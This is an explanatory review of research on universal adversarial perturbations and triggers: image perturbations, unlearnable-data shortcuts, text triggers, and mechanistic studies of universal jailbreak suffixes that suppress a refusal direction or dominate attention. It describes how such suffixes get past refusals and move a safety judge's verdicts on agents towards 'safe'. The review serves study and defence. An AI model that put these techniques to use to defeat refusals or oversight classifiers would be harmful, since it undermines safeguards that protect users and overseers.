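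Park and colleagues used ten broad ImageNet classes, such as dog, bird and truck, and random target labels. A universal perturbation fails on some images, so they kept only the images on which it produced the target class and reduced the input-specific dataset to match. New networks trained on input-specific perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy, while those trained on universal ones reached 23.2%, where chance is 10%. The gap was similar when they limited the change to each pixel instead of the perturbation's total length (78.7% and 26.5%), and on CIFAR-10 (64.3% and 23.3%).

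They then varied the size of the base set.

| Images in the base set | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network (%) | 74.5 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 34.3 | 21.8 | 19.1 |

The decline is uneven, but most of it happens by 16 images, long before a perturbation is fully universal. (The last figure is below 23.2% perhaps because these runs all used one group of training settings, while the main comparison used the best of several.)

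One possible explanation is that when two images share a perturbation, only half its length is available for each. To test this, Park and colleagues halved the permitted length of the input-specific perturbations. Accuracy was 76.6%, far above the 57.1% for full-length perturbations shared by two images. So computing a perturbation for several images at once seems to change what it contains. Using similar images in each base set hardly helped. Accuracy was still only 23.9% when every set came from a single class and 27.1% when it came from a single subclass, such as one type of dog.

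A plausible reason is that an input-specific perturbation can use whatever features are easiest to change in that image, perhaps the background color in one and the texture of fur in another. Over thousands of images, these perturbations use many features, while a universal perturbation can use only the few that work in nearly every image.

Because 23.2% is so low, leakage of robust features could account for all of it. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the shifted-label test with universal perturbations under the per-pixel limit, and accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%. They also trained linear classifiers on the random-label data using features from existing networks. Features from an adversarially trained network gave 22.3%, and features from an ordinary one gave 36.9%, so leakage probably contributes a good deal. The best evidence that universal perturbations contain any non-robust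 features is the accuracy in the shifted-label test, which was nine points above chance even though leakage would lower it.

They also amplified a universal perturbation made for an ordinary network and added it to images given to an adversarially trained one. If the perturbation consisted of robust features, a strong enough version should have affected the second network, but none of the amplified versions did.

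### Recognizable patterns that teach little

When magnified, many of the universal perturbations resemble their target class. Those aimed at "bird" contain faint birds' heads, and others contain outlines of cars or mushrooms. Input-specific perturbations look like noise. Park and colleagues tested whether the network responds to the recognizable parts by cutting 64 random patches from a perturbation, scaling them to equal norm and testing each one separately. The patches with the highest attack success rates were the easiest to recognize, though the researchers judged recognizability by eye.

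The universal perturbations also kept some of their effect after being shifted across the image, while input-specific ones fell to chance when moved by more than eight pixels. This is not very surprising, because a universal perturbation works on most images, including shifted ones. If the network gives an image and its shifted copy the same label, then adding the perturbation to a shifted image has the same effect as adding a shifted perturbation to the original. Park and colleagues sketch this argument. By the same reasoning, a universal perturbation should survive any transformation that leaves both the images and the network's answers much the same.

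*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of results from Ilyas and colleagues, describes non-robust features as useful for prediction but unrecognizable to people. The universal perturbations are nearly the opposite, because people can partly recognize them but a new network trained on them learns little that helps with real photographs.

A perturbation can have one of these properties without the other. A person needs only one good resemblance to recognize a bird's head. For a new network to classify real birds, whatever it learned from the perturbation must be present in most photographs of birds and absent from most others. One faint outline in one pose would match few photographs of birds, but a slight difference in texture that nobody could name might be present in almost all of them. The two properties also change at different base-set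 sizes. Accuracy had more than halved by 16 images, but clear pictures of the target appeared only at about 64 or more.

### A dominant feature in one network

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, studied universal perturbations without retraining. They recorded the 1,000 class scores that VGG-19 gives to an image alone, to a perturbation alone and to the two added together, then measured how well each separate set of scores correlated with the combined set. To check the measure, they added ordinary photographs together in pairs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the combined picture got the same label as one of the two photographs, and the correlation identified which one in 96% of those cases.

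The combined scores followed a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" and had almost no correlation with the image. They followed the image more closely when the perturbation was input-specific, even though the label changed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that universal perturbations are themselves features and that "images behave like noise to them", while an input-specific perturbation forms features of the target class only in combination with its image. Untargeted universal perturbations dominated the images less strongly.

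If the images act only as background, it shouldn't matter much which ones an attacker uses to compute the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues tried ImageNet and three unrelated photograph collections, and for GoogLeNet the average attack success rate stayed between 58.9% and 60.0%. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the choice of background does matter to some extent.

This finding need not contradict that of Park and colleagues, because a feature can dominate one network's output without being useful for classifying real photographs. Zhang and colleagues' tests on other networks suggest that such dominance is often specific to one network. The table gives results, in percent, for some of their "sea lion" perturbations.

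| Computed for | Tested on | Any change of label | Labeled "sea lion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 93.6 | 82.9 |
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 83.0 | 13.7 |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 36.7 | 0.01 |
| GoogLeNet | GoogLeNet | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | 50.5 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 55.1 | 1.63 |

Except when transferred between the two VGG networks, the perturbations changed 35% to 60% of labels on other networks but produced "sea lion" at most 1.63% of the time. A random guess among the 1,000 classes would produce it 0.1% of the time.

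These results help reconcile the strong transfer in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' cross-network table with the weak transfer that Park and colleagues found. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted every changed label, whereas Park and colleagues considered only images on which the perturbation had fooled the source network, and counted only those that received the target class. Park and colleagues also claimed that universal perturbations transfer less than input-specific ones for every target class, which is compatible with a high absolute fooling rate.

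A high untargeted fooling rate across networks is weak evidence that the networks share predictive features, because a perturbation can change the labels of two networks just by disrupting something both depend on, such as edge detection. A perturbation that makes both networks produce the same wrong label has to contain something that both use as evidence for that class.

### Training on one fixed pattern per class

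The converse experiment is to add a fixed pattern to the training data to see what a network learns. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted to make personal photographs useless to anyone training a model on them without permission. They gave each class one faint pattern, added it to every training image of that class and left the labels correct. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images labeled 16.4% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.0% after normal training. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 2.7%.

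Huang and colleagues had optimized those patterns to be easy to learn, but random noise also worked if each class had its own fixed sample. When every image got different random noise, the network learned normally. A random pattern doesn't resemble any object or target a weakness of any network, so the network must use it because it is consistently paired with a label.

A network that has learned such a shortcut should make input-agnostic errors. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) describes how to check this by adding the class patterns to test images. If the pattern alone determines the label, accuracy should be about 100% when the pattern matches the image's true class and about 0% when it doesn't. The paper concludes that networks learn the shortcut. These patterns cover the whole training set and ruin accuracy on clean images, whereas a planted trigger leaves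 normal behavior intact.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, investigated why networks prefer such patterns to the content of the images. They took perturbations from several methods of spoiling training data, including methods that use a different perturbation for every image, and trained a linear model to predict the class from the perturbation alone. The model fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the perturbations, but only 49.9% of clean images. They then generated linearly separable perturbations without using any network, and these spoiled training about as effectively as the originals. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) used only linear classifiers to design its perturbations.

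*One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) claims that gradient descent causes the preference because it always finds the solution with the smallest norm. This overstates the theorems on maximum margins, which guarantee only a stationary point and assume very long training. The preference is still consistent with those theorems, because a rule based on one clear pattern per class can reach a given margin with small weights.

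Some of these networks do learn useful features from the images. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) retrained only the last layer of such networks on 5,000 clean images. The best accuracy for a network trained on random class-wise noise was 66.8%, compared with 36.0% for a network with random weights. The network learned the useful features in the first epochs of training, before it came to rely on the noise. With the optimized class-wise patterns, the best accuracy was only 34.1%. They also found an effective set of perturbations that a linear model cannot separate, so perturbations don't have to be linearly separable to spoil the training data.

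Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also undid the class-wise shortcut. They trained a linear classifier on the altered images, removed the directions that classifier used from every image, and trained a new network on the results. The new network learned to classify clean images, though not as well as one trained on clean data.

These experiments show that a shortcut in the data can cause an input-agnostic failure, but not that ordinary universal perturbations arise this way, since normal photographs have no fixed pattern that appears in every image of a class.

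They do suggest another reason for the low accuracy that Park and colleagues found with universal perturbations. In that training set too, a small number of recurring patterns predict the labels. A new network could memorize those patterns without learning what they have in common with real birds or trucks. If so, the 23.2% accuracy underestimates how much predictive signal the perturbations contain. A linear classifier using an ordinary network's features reached 36.9%, which also suggests an underestimate, although those features came from training on clean photographs.

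Park and colleagues tried using a larger number of distinct perturbations for each class, but this raised accuracy only slightly. They noticed that perturbations for the same class looked much alike, even when they penalized similarity, and suspected that most contain nearly the same signal. If so, adding more wouldn't prevent memorization.

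## Trigger searches in language models and the patterns they expose

Text is better than images for testing whether input-agnostic failures come from shortcuts. Ordinary texts share words, and some words occur much more often with one label than with the others, whereas ordinary photographs of a class share no fixed pattern. People can also read a trigger and look up its words in the training data.

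### How a search finds a trigger

For text, a small change is a short string that leaves the correct answer the same, and readers can always see it. The search also differs from that for an image perturbation, because an attacker can change a pixel by 4% but not a word. A language model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and the gradient of the loss shows which direction in embedding space would help the attack. But most points in that space don't correspond to any token, so the search has to jump from one token to another.

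Wallace and colleagues chose a target output, joined the same placeholder words to a batch of inputs, and averaged the gradient over the batch. They then swapped in the vocabulary words that the average gradient favored, and repeated this until the trigger t had a low average loss L(ỹ, f(t; x)) over the inputs x, where ỹ is the target output. Because of the averaging, a word that helps on only one input has little chance of selection. (Later researchers adapted such searches to find strings that override a chat model's refusals.)

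Adding the words "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of each movie review cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search that found these words had excluded words that express a sentiment. With a one-word trigger, accuracy fell to 46%, and with ten words it fell to 13%.

### Word associations in an inference dataset

The clearest results came from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the second sentence. When that word was "nobody", one model labeled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions.

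According to the abstract, accuracy on entailments fell from 89.94% to 0.55%. The first number is the average for three models without a trigger, and the second matches their average with the trigger "championship". With "nobody", the average was lower, at 0.23%. The search used only two of the three models, but the third did just as badly.

To find out whether the trigger words reflected the data, Wallace and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word with each label:

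PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ].

PMI is zero if the word occurs with the label as often as chance predicts. With three equally common labels, a word that occurs only in contradictions has a PMI of log 3 with the contradiction label.

They then checked how the trigger words ranked among all words in the dataset. All ten listed words that pushed models towards "contradiction", including "nobody", "sleeping" and "cats", were above the 97th percentile for that label. For "neutral", eight of the ten were above the 98th percentile. For "entailment", only five were above the 95th, and one was at the 22nd.

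The triggers for "entailment" also mostly failed. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and no fixed word can increase the overlap in every pair. If so, a search for universal triggers will miss real shortcuts that depend on how the parts of an input relate to each other.

They also tested the association in the other direction, using the words with the highest PMI for "contradiction" as triggers without any search. The words "no", "tv" and "naked" reduced one model's accuracy on entailments to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%, as we would expect if the model had learned a shortcut from the data.

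### Planted answers in reading comprehension

In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, a model answers a question by selecting a span of text from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues planted an answer at the start of each paragraph and used the search to choose the words around it. They counted a success only if the model selected exactly the planted answer. For "why" questions, the planted answer was a violent phrase unrelated to the paragraphs.

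The trigger worked on 31.6% of the 155 "why" questions for the model it was made for, and on 49.7% for another model. The widely quoted 72% comes from a shortened trigger, chosen by testing deletions on that other model. The planted phrase alone succeeded only 0.6% of the time on the original model and 12.9% on the other, so most of the effect came from the words around it.

Word counts only partly explain those words. "Because" has the highest PMI just before the answer to a "why" question, but the trigger also contained "why" and "how", which never appear there. When Wallace and colleagues built triggers from high-PMI words alone, none worked on "why" questions. For "who", "when" and "where" questions, the best ones succeeded 20% to 29% of the time on the original model, compared with 14% to 29% for the planted answer alone.

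They found better evidence for a broader tendency to select whatever looks like the right type of answer. The "who" trigger still succeeded 40.8% of the time with another person's name in place of the planted one, and replacing the planted phrase in the "why" trigger raised its success rate to 44.5%. When they cut each question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. This test is less convincing, because a planted name is a reasonable answer to "who?".

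### From a trigger to a shortcut

The argument that a trigger exposes a shortcut has four steps:

1. One fixed string pushes the model towards the same output on most inputs outside the base set.
2. The string doesn't change the correct answer, so these outputs are errors.
3. Something in the string is associated with that output in the training data.
4. The model responds to the string because of that association.

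A high attack success rate establishes only the first step.

It is often unclear whether the outputs are errors. "Sad" also works as an SNLI trigger, by pushing entailments towards "neutral". But if the second sentence says that someone is sad and the first doesn't, "neutral" may be the right label. Negation is a bigger problem. In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) found that negation words dominated the triggers for fact-checking models, and that some of them reversed the meaning of the claim. If someone adds "not" to a true claim, a fact-checker should change its verdict. The SNLI result for "tv" is better evidence than the result for "nobody", because "tv" doesn't contradict anything.

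Extra words of any kind might also confuse the model, and *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) includes a control for this. It identified words that a question-answering model relied on too heavily when choosing operations such as "next" or "last". Adding phrases built from these words cut the model's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, though the phrases added no content to the questions. Similar phrases built from words that had little influence on the model cut accuracy only to 27.1%, so most of the damage came from the particular words rather than the added length.

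The association with the training data is harder to interpret. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (2021), by Li, Liu and colleagues, compared three types of text classifier: LSTMs, which process words in sequence, convolutional networks, which respond to short runs of words, and self-attention networks, which combine information from all the words at once. Li and colleagues separately tested the five words with the highest PMI for the target label in a set of movie reviews as triggers. The words fooled the LSTM on 10% to 20% of reviews and the convolutional network on 10% to 50%, but never fooled the self-attention network. They concluded that self-attention protects against such associations.

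Their other results show that the protection is unreliable. They repeated the trigger search on models with embeddings pre-trained on large collections of text. GloVe and FastText assign each word one fixed vector, while BERT's vectors also depend on the surrounding words. The table gives the attack success rates (%) on movie reviews for Wallace and colleagues' search method.

| Classifier | No pre-trained embeddings | GloVe | FastText | BERT |
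|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53 | 43 | 85 | 43 |
| Convolutional | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Self-attention | 43 | 100 | 100 | 16 |

With GloVe or FastText, the self-attention network became as vulnerable as the convolutional one. The same happened on Yelp reviews, with success rates of 97% and 98%, though not on news topics. Triggers also tended to transfer best between models that used the same embeddings. This suggests some of the vulnerability comes from the text used to train the embeddings. If so, counting words in the reviews would not reveal that part. A word that never appears in the reviews could work as a trigger if its vector is close to those of words that do.

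The reported word counts raise two further problems. In the movie reviews, where the target label is "negative", the table lists "refreshingly" as occurring only with the target label and "mess" as almost never occurring with it. The table may have the two labels swapped. If so, the self-attention network's triggers contain the words that are associated with the target label, the opposite of what Li and colleagues concluded. The Yelp counts look right, but PMI doesn't separate accidental associations from those that come from a word's meaning. One trigger word there, "Horrible", occurs in negative reviews 4,136 times out of 4,158, but this is hardly a shortcut, because putting "Horrible" in front of a positive review makes the review more negative.

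Triggers can also be found with little or no data. Li and colleagues needed only one example, which they varied by adding noise to its embeddings or scaling them. For movie reviews, 16 of the 21 trigger words they found this way also appeared in triggers from the ordinary search. *Finding the Cheat Code* describes MINIMAL, a method that uses the model's weights and no examples. Its five-token trigger reduced accuracy on positive movie reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, and on SNLI a trigger reduced accuracy on entailments from 90.95% to below 0.6%.

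*Finding the Cheat Code* attributes such triggers to the dynamics of training. Its result doesn't establish this, because the weights come from the training data and may simply store its associations. The result does show that the search needs almost no information about the inputs, just as unrelated photographs worked well as base sets for universal perturbations of images.

To show that the association causes the failure, someone would have to retrain the model on data without that association and check whether the trigger still works. Guessing triggers from the SNLI word counts comes close to this test, but it doesn't show how much the model would still respond to "tv" if the word were equally common with all three labels.

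### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Rajeev and colleagues added triggers made of ordinary sentences to mathematics problems, and the models they attacked are far more capable than the classifiers of 2019. The abstract reports an increase of more than 300% in the likelihood of a wrong answer, but the actual increase is smaller. DeepSeek R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, so "300%" means three times the baseline, an increase of 200%. For the smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the rate rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%.

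Even this comparison may be unfair. A problem counts toward the 4.5% if any of the three triggers led to a wrong answer, so the model had three chances to fail. If the triggers had no effect and the model failed independently 1.5% of the time, it would fail at least once in three attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%, slightly more than the observed 8.0%. Real errors are not independent, because they cluster on hard problems, so three harmless sentences would probably raise the rate by less than this. But unless the baseline also allowed three attempts, the combined figures are weak evidence that the triggers have any effect.

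The single-trigger results avoid this problem. The strongest trigger doubled R1's error rate. With 225 problems, a rate of 1.5% means three or four errors, so doubling it adds only three or four more, although Rajeev and colleagues averaged over six runs.

The triggers also made answers longer. Response length more than doubled in 16.2% of cases for R1 and 9.9% for OpenAI's o1. Length varies between runs on the same problem, so these figures need a baseline too.

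One of R1's solutions illustrates how a trigger can work. The problem asks for the side of a triangle, and R1 normally finds the correct answer, 61. Adding a question about whether the answer might be around 175 lengthened R1's response from 2,346 tokens to 16,420. R1 made a mistake, reached a contradiction, and then treated the added question as a hint, noting that the problem suggested a value near 175 and giving 175 as its answer.

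A later version of the study used 1,000 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, some models became up to 700% more likely to give a wrong answer. Telling the models to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. Fine-tuning helped some models, but new triggers still caused errors. The fine-tuned models had probably learned to ignore only the sentences they had seen, because learning to ignore irrelevant text in general should have protected them from new triggers too. The models in both versions date from 2025 or earlier, and their error rates may not apply to the much stronger reasoning models of late 2026.

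### Obedience or a pattern of words

A trigger made of readable words might work because the model follows it as an instruction. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested this on Jev, a commercial "typed decision model" from TypeSafe. Jev receives a developer's question and, in a separate field, the content to judge. It returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The attacker could change only the content.

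Liu and colleagues used nine datasets with one yes-or-no question each, such as whether a news text is about sports. For each dataset, they searched for a suffix of at most 32 tokens that changed Jev's correct "yes" to "no", using ten documents and the probabilities Jev returned. They barred words related to the question's subject so that the correct answer would stay the same. They left a set of movie reviews out of their totals because added words can change a review's sentiment. On 264 new documents that Jev had classified correctly and confidently, the suffixes changed 114 answers (43%), while a neutral note changed none.

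A separate search for each document succeeded on only 58 of 180 documents, or 32%. Each of these searches stopped after 2,000 queries, while the universal search could try 5,000 suffixes on ten documents each. Because the universal search had this larger budget, the result doesn't mean that the model is more vulnerable to universal suffixes.

Neither commands to output the wrong answer nor a forged copy of Jev's own output changed any correct answer in 10,240 paired tests on emails. This suggests that Jev does not obey instructions in the content, because plain commands should have worked best if it did. None of the nine suffixes commands Jev to output an answer. Five share a frame that resembles a question about whether the negative answer is accurate.

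Liu and colleagues then asked each question in two forms, as a statement to judge true or false and as a choice between named options. They also added a "boundary instruction" to the developer's question, which told Jev to treat the content as untrusted and not to follow instructions in it. The suffixes changed 155 true-or-false answers with this instruction, compared with 122 in a new run without it. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that Jev was not obeying the suffixes, since the warning should have reduced their effect if it was.

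The totals hide two opposite results, however. The table gives the number of documents whose answer changed.

| Suffixes | Documents | True or false | True or false, with boundary instruction | Choice | Choice, with boundary instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with the full question frame | 150 | 80 | 148 | 0 | 0 |
| Four others | 114 | 42 | 7 | 34 | 8 |

The five framed suffixes changed many true-or-false answers but none of the choices, although Jev answered both forms in the same request and from the same content. An instruction to answer "no" should affect both, so the suffixes do not behave like instructions. When Liu and colleagues searched for suffixes that would change the choices on two of these datasets, they found different ones, which changed 22 of 60 choices but only 2 of 60 true-or-false answers.

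For the other four suffixes, the results of the same tests are fairly consistent with the suffixes acting as instructions. These suffixes affected both forms of the question, and the boundary instruction removed most of their effect. One of them contains words such as "override" and "instead". The claim that the suffixes "do not act as instructions" is therefore well supported for only five of the nine.

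The boundary instruction probably strengthened the framed suffixes because the two share some words, including "question". When Liu and colleagues deleted "question" from the suffixes for three of the datasets, the suffixes stopped working with the plain question but still changed 30, 27 and 19 of 30 answers with the boundary instruction. The developer's instruction seems to have supplied the missing part of the pattern. Rewording it to avoid the shared words would test this.

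Liu and colleagues also found that the suffixes had no effect when they shuffled the tokens, deleted the word for the negative answer, or kept only that word. When they swapped that word for its opposite, the suffixes changed 3% of answers. They treat these results as evidence against the idea that the model obeys the suffixes as instructions, but an instruction would also stop working if someone deleted or reversed the answer it asks for, or scrambled its words. Deleting "question" is more informative, because that word doesn't request anything. Paraphrasing the suffixes would also be a useful test.

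The suffixes also worked on other tasks. Liu and colleagues found one using full scientific papers and a question about computer science, and it changed 90% to 100% of answers on five other datasets, including news and patents. Its effect therefore can't depend on an association between certain words and computer science. If it exploits a shortcut, the shortcut concerns the format of the decision rather than the subject. The same may be true for language-model judges that give high scores to empty answers. Suffixes of this kind also moved Jev's judgments of AI agents' behavior towards "safe". TypeSafe hasn't released Jev's weights, so outside researchers can't check what happens inside the model.

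### Nonsense triggers and the geometry of embeddings

Some triggers have neither a clear meaning nor an obvious association with the output. Wallace and colleagues found a nonsensical six-token trigger that made the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce racist text. The trigger included the name of an ethnic group, but that name alone led to explicitly racist text in only 2% of samples, compared with 63% for the whole trigger. The trigger also worked in 58% of samples from a version of GPT-2 three times as large. These rates come from repeated samples with the trigger as the only input, so they don't measure success across different inputs. Wallace and colleagues also show examples with other text added.

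The search optimizes a trigger to make certain target texts likely, and those texts occupy a region of the model's embedding space. In *Why Do Universal Adversarial Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) proposed that triggers work because their vectors approximate the meaning of that region, even though the tokens look like nonsense to a person. As evidence, they compared the internal representations of triggers and other texts in the smallest GPT-2.

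This would explain why the trigger could still work when Wallace and colleagues replaced one group's name with another's, since the meaning of the region would stay much the same. It would also help explain why a nonsensical trigger works, because the model would be responding to it much as it responds to a readable racist passage. The failure would then show how the model represents text, and we would not need a separate shortcut to explain it.

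But similar representations are weak evidence of a cause, because any string that leads a model to produce racist text probably puts it into a similar state by the time it starts writing. The proposal also can't rely on the embeddings of the separate tokens alone, because their average doesn't depend on word order, while the effect of some triggers does. Shuffling the words around the planted answer in the SQuAD trigger for "why" questions cut its average success rate from 31.6% to 1.7%, and shuffling the Jev suffixes removed their effect. Order matters less for other SQuAD triggers, such as the one for "who" questions, whose success rate fell only from 34.4% to 27.8%. Where order matters, later layers must combine the tokens into something that their separate vectors don't contain. Researchers can test whether this combined representation causes the output by changing it directly inside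 the model.

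## How an appended string overrides a prompt inside a language model

The most detailed tests of this kind concern refusals. Safety-trained language models refuse harmful requests, but a search can often find a short string, usually gibberish, that makes a model comply when appended to a request. If one suffix works on many requests, it probably interferes with something the model does in processing all of them. Researchers have looked for this shared processing by recording and altering the internal activity of small open models.

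### How widely one suffix works

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran such a search 300 times on Gemma2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, targeting a single request each time. They collected 1,200 suffixes, including strings from intermediate steps, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

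Even the strongest suffixes fail in many contexts. But each was made for a single request, and in image classifiers, making a perturbation for a single image gives an ordinary input-specific one. If a suffix made for one request also works on hundreds of others, the model probably handles those requests similarly.

A model's vulnerability to one suffix used for many requests can differ a lot from its vulnerability to suffixes tailored to each request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, report results for both on HarmBench, a standard test with 159 harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

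| Model | One suffix for many requests | A separate suffix for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.0 | 34.5 |
| Llama-2 13B | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 5.5 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 73.3 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 75.5 | 83.5 |

The smallest and largest Llama-2 models were about equally vulnerable to suffixes tailored to each request, but a shared suffix worked almost four times as often on the smallest model as on the largest. On the Qwen models, a shared suffix did nearly as well as tailored ones. Some gap between tailored and shared suffixes is unsurprising, because searching separately for each request gives more chances to succeed.

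### The path from the suffix to the reply

Software wraps each request to a chat model in a template of special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. The template tokens after the request are the last ones the model processes before it starts its reply.

For every token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds to it. Most of a layer's computation uses one token's vector at a time, but attention moves information between tokens. For each token, attention assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted sum of their transformed vectors to that token's residual stream.

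Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a suffix can change what the model computes at tokens after the request, but not at the tokens of the request itself.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested which later tokens matter by blocking one group of tokens at a time from attending to the suffix in 1,000 successful attacks. Nearly every attack failed when the template tokens could not attend to the suffix, but attacks failed only occasionally when the opening words of the reply could not.

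A suffix does more than make the model begin its reply with a word such as "Sure". When the researchers supplied an agreeable opening themselves and repeated the test, blocking attention from the template tokens still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes, so the loss of that opening doesn't fully explain why the blocked attacks failed.

The researchers also tried the reverse, using 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same request, but the attack had succeeded on only one. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one, and this made most of the failed attacks succeed. Also copying the outputs at the first few tokens of the reply raised the success rate only slightly.

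We would expect both results if the model had an internal bottleneck. The copying test is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the copied outputs also contain information from the request and from the other template tokens. The test shows that activity at the template tokens largely determines the outcome, but not that the suffix's contribution alone is enough to produce it.

### How much the suffix contributes

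To measure a suffix's influence on the last template token, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output there into contributions from different tokens. Let yᵢ be the vector that token i contributes in a given layer, and let y be the sum of all these vectors. The dominance score of a group of tokens T is

D(T) = (Σ yᵢ)·y / ‖y‖², summed over the tokens i in T.

The scores of all tokens add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix scores 12/16 = 0.75 and the rest scores 0.25. Each score depends only on the part of the contribution that lies along the total, so the second coordinates, which cancel, don't affect it.

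Optimized suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high in the upper half of the network as other added text, including random words, a historical fact, formatting instructions and handwritten commands to comply. In some layers, nearly all of the attention output came from the optimized suffix and almost none from the request.

The handwritten commands help test whether the model is simply obeying the suffix. If it were, a plain command should dominate the last token about as much as gibberish does, but it doesn't. The test isn't conclusive, because dominance measures how much a suffix contributes, not what it means. Ben-Tov and colleagues' example of an optimized suffix also contains fragments of an instruction to agree, so obedience may be part of the effect.

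More dominant suffixes tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance at layer 20 and the share of requests on which a suffix worked was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the correlation was 0.62. The correlation persisted on Gemma2 when the researchers measured dominance only on requests that the model still refused, so dominance isn't just a side effect of success.

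A correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' ranks. The uncertainty is probably larger than the interval indicates, because some suffixes came from the same search run. The suffixes that worked most widely all had very high dominance, so high dominance may be necessary but not sufficient for wide success.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also used dominance to design a defense. Of the attention contributions from the user's input to the template tokens, they cut the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size, which doesn't require knowing which tokens belong to the suffix. The researchers had chosen test prompts so that attacks succeeded 60% of the time on every model without the defense. With it, attack success fell to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, while scores on ordinary tasks fell by about two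 percentage points or less. This is good causal evidence that a few strong attention contributions drive the attacks, but weaker evidence that the defense would last, because the researchers had optimized the suffixes on undefended models.

The account may apply only to strings that come after the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) tested optimized strings placed before it. Many of these attacks also succeeded, but in most layers the request received more attention than the string. The measurements aren't directly comparable, because this study measured attention from the reply rather than from the template tokens. Still, a string before the request can change how the model represents the request itself, which a suffix can't do.

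All these suffixes also came from one family of searches, and the models that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied had at most 8 billion parameters. Many of the stronger models of late 2026 write out their reasoning before answering, which puts many more tokens between the template and the final reply. It is an open question whether a few template tokens matter as much in those models.

### A direction that controls refusal

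Dominance measures how much a suffix contributes at the template tokens, but not the effect of that contribution. One effect is to suppress a direction in the residual stream that controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

To find it, they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and averaged the residual-stream vectors at a given layer and template token. The difference between the two averages,

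r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless),

points from the typical harmless request towards the typical harmful one. Each combination of layer and template token gives a candidate for r. They chose the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate requests while changing little else.

One test of whether the direction causes refusals is to remove it from the model's activity by replacing every residual-stream vector x with x − (x·r̂)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests refused far fewer after this change. Adding r in one layer made models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed most general test scores, so the intervention doesn't simply damage the model.

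Arditi and colleagues then examined one optimized suffix on the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. Activity along the refusal direction was high for harmful requests and stayed high when they appended random tokens. With the optimized suffix, it fell to about the level for harmless requests. They also examined the eight attention heads (units that compute attention in parallel) that normally contributed most to the direction. These heads shifted their attention from the request to the suffix, which fits the later dominance results.

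In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a much larger scale, with 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. For each request and suffix, they measured the "push", how far activity along the refusal direction drops when the suffix is present. When the push was larger, the suffix was more likely to succeed on requests it had not been optimized for. With the other measured factors at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 20 to 40 on the other three models.

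The similarity of the requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model. This counts against an explanation based on word associations like those behind the SNLI triggers. A suffix that relied on words associated with one topic should work much better on related requests than on unrelated ones.

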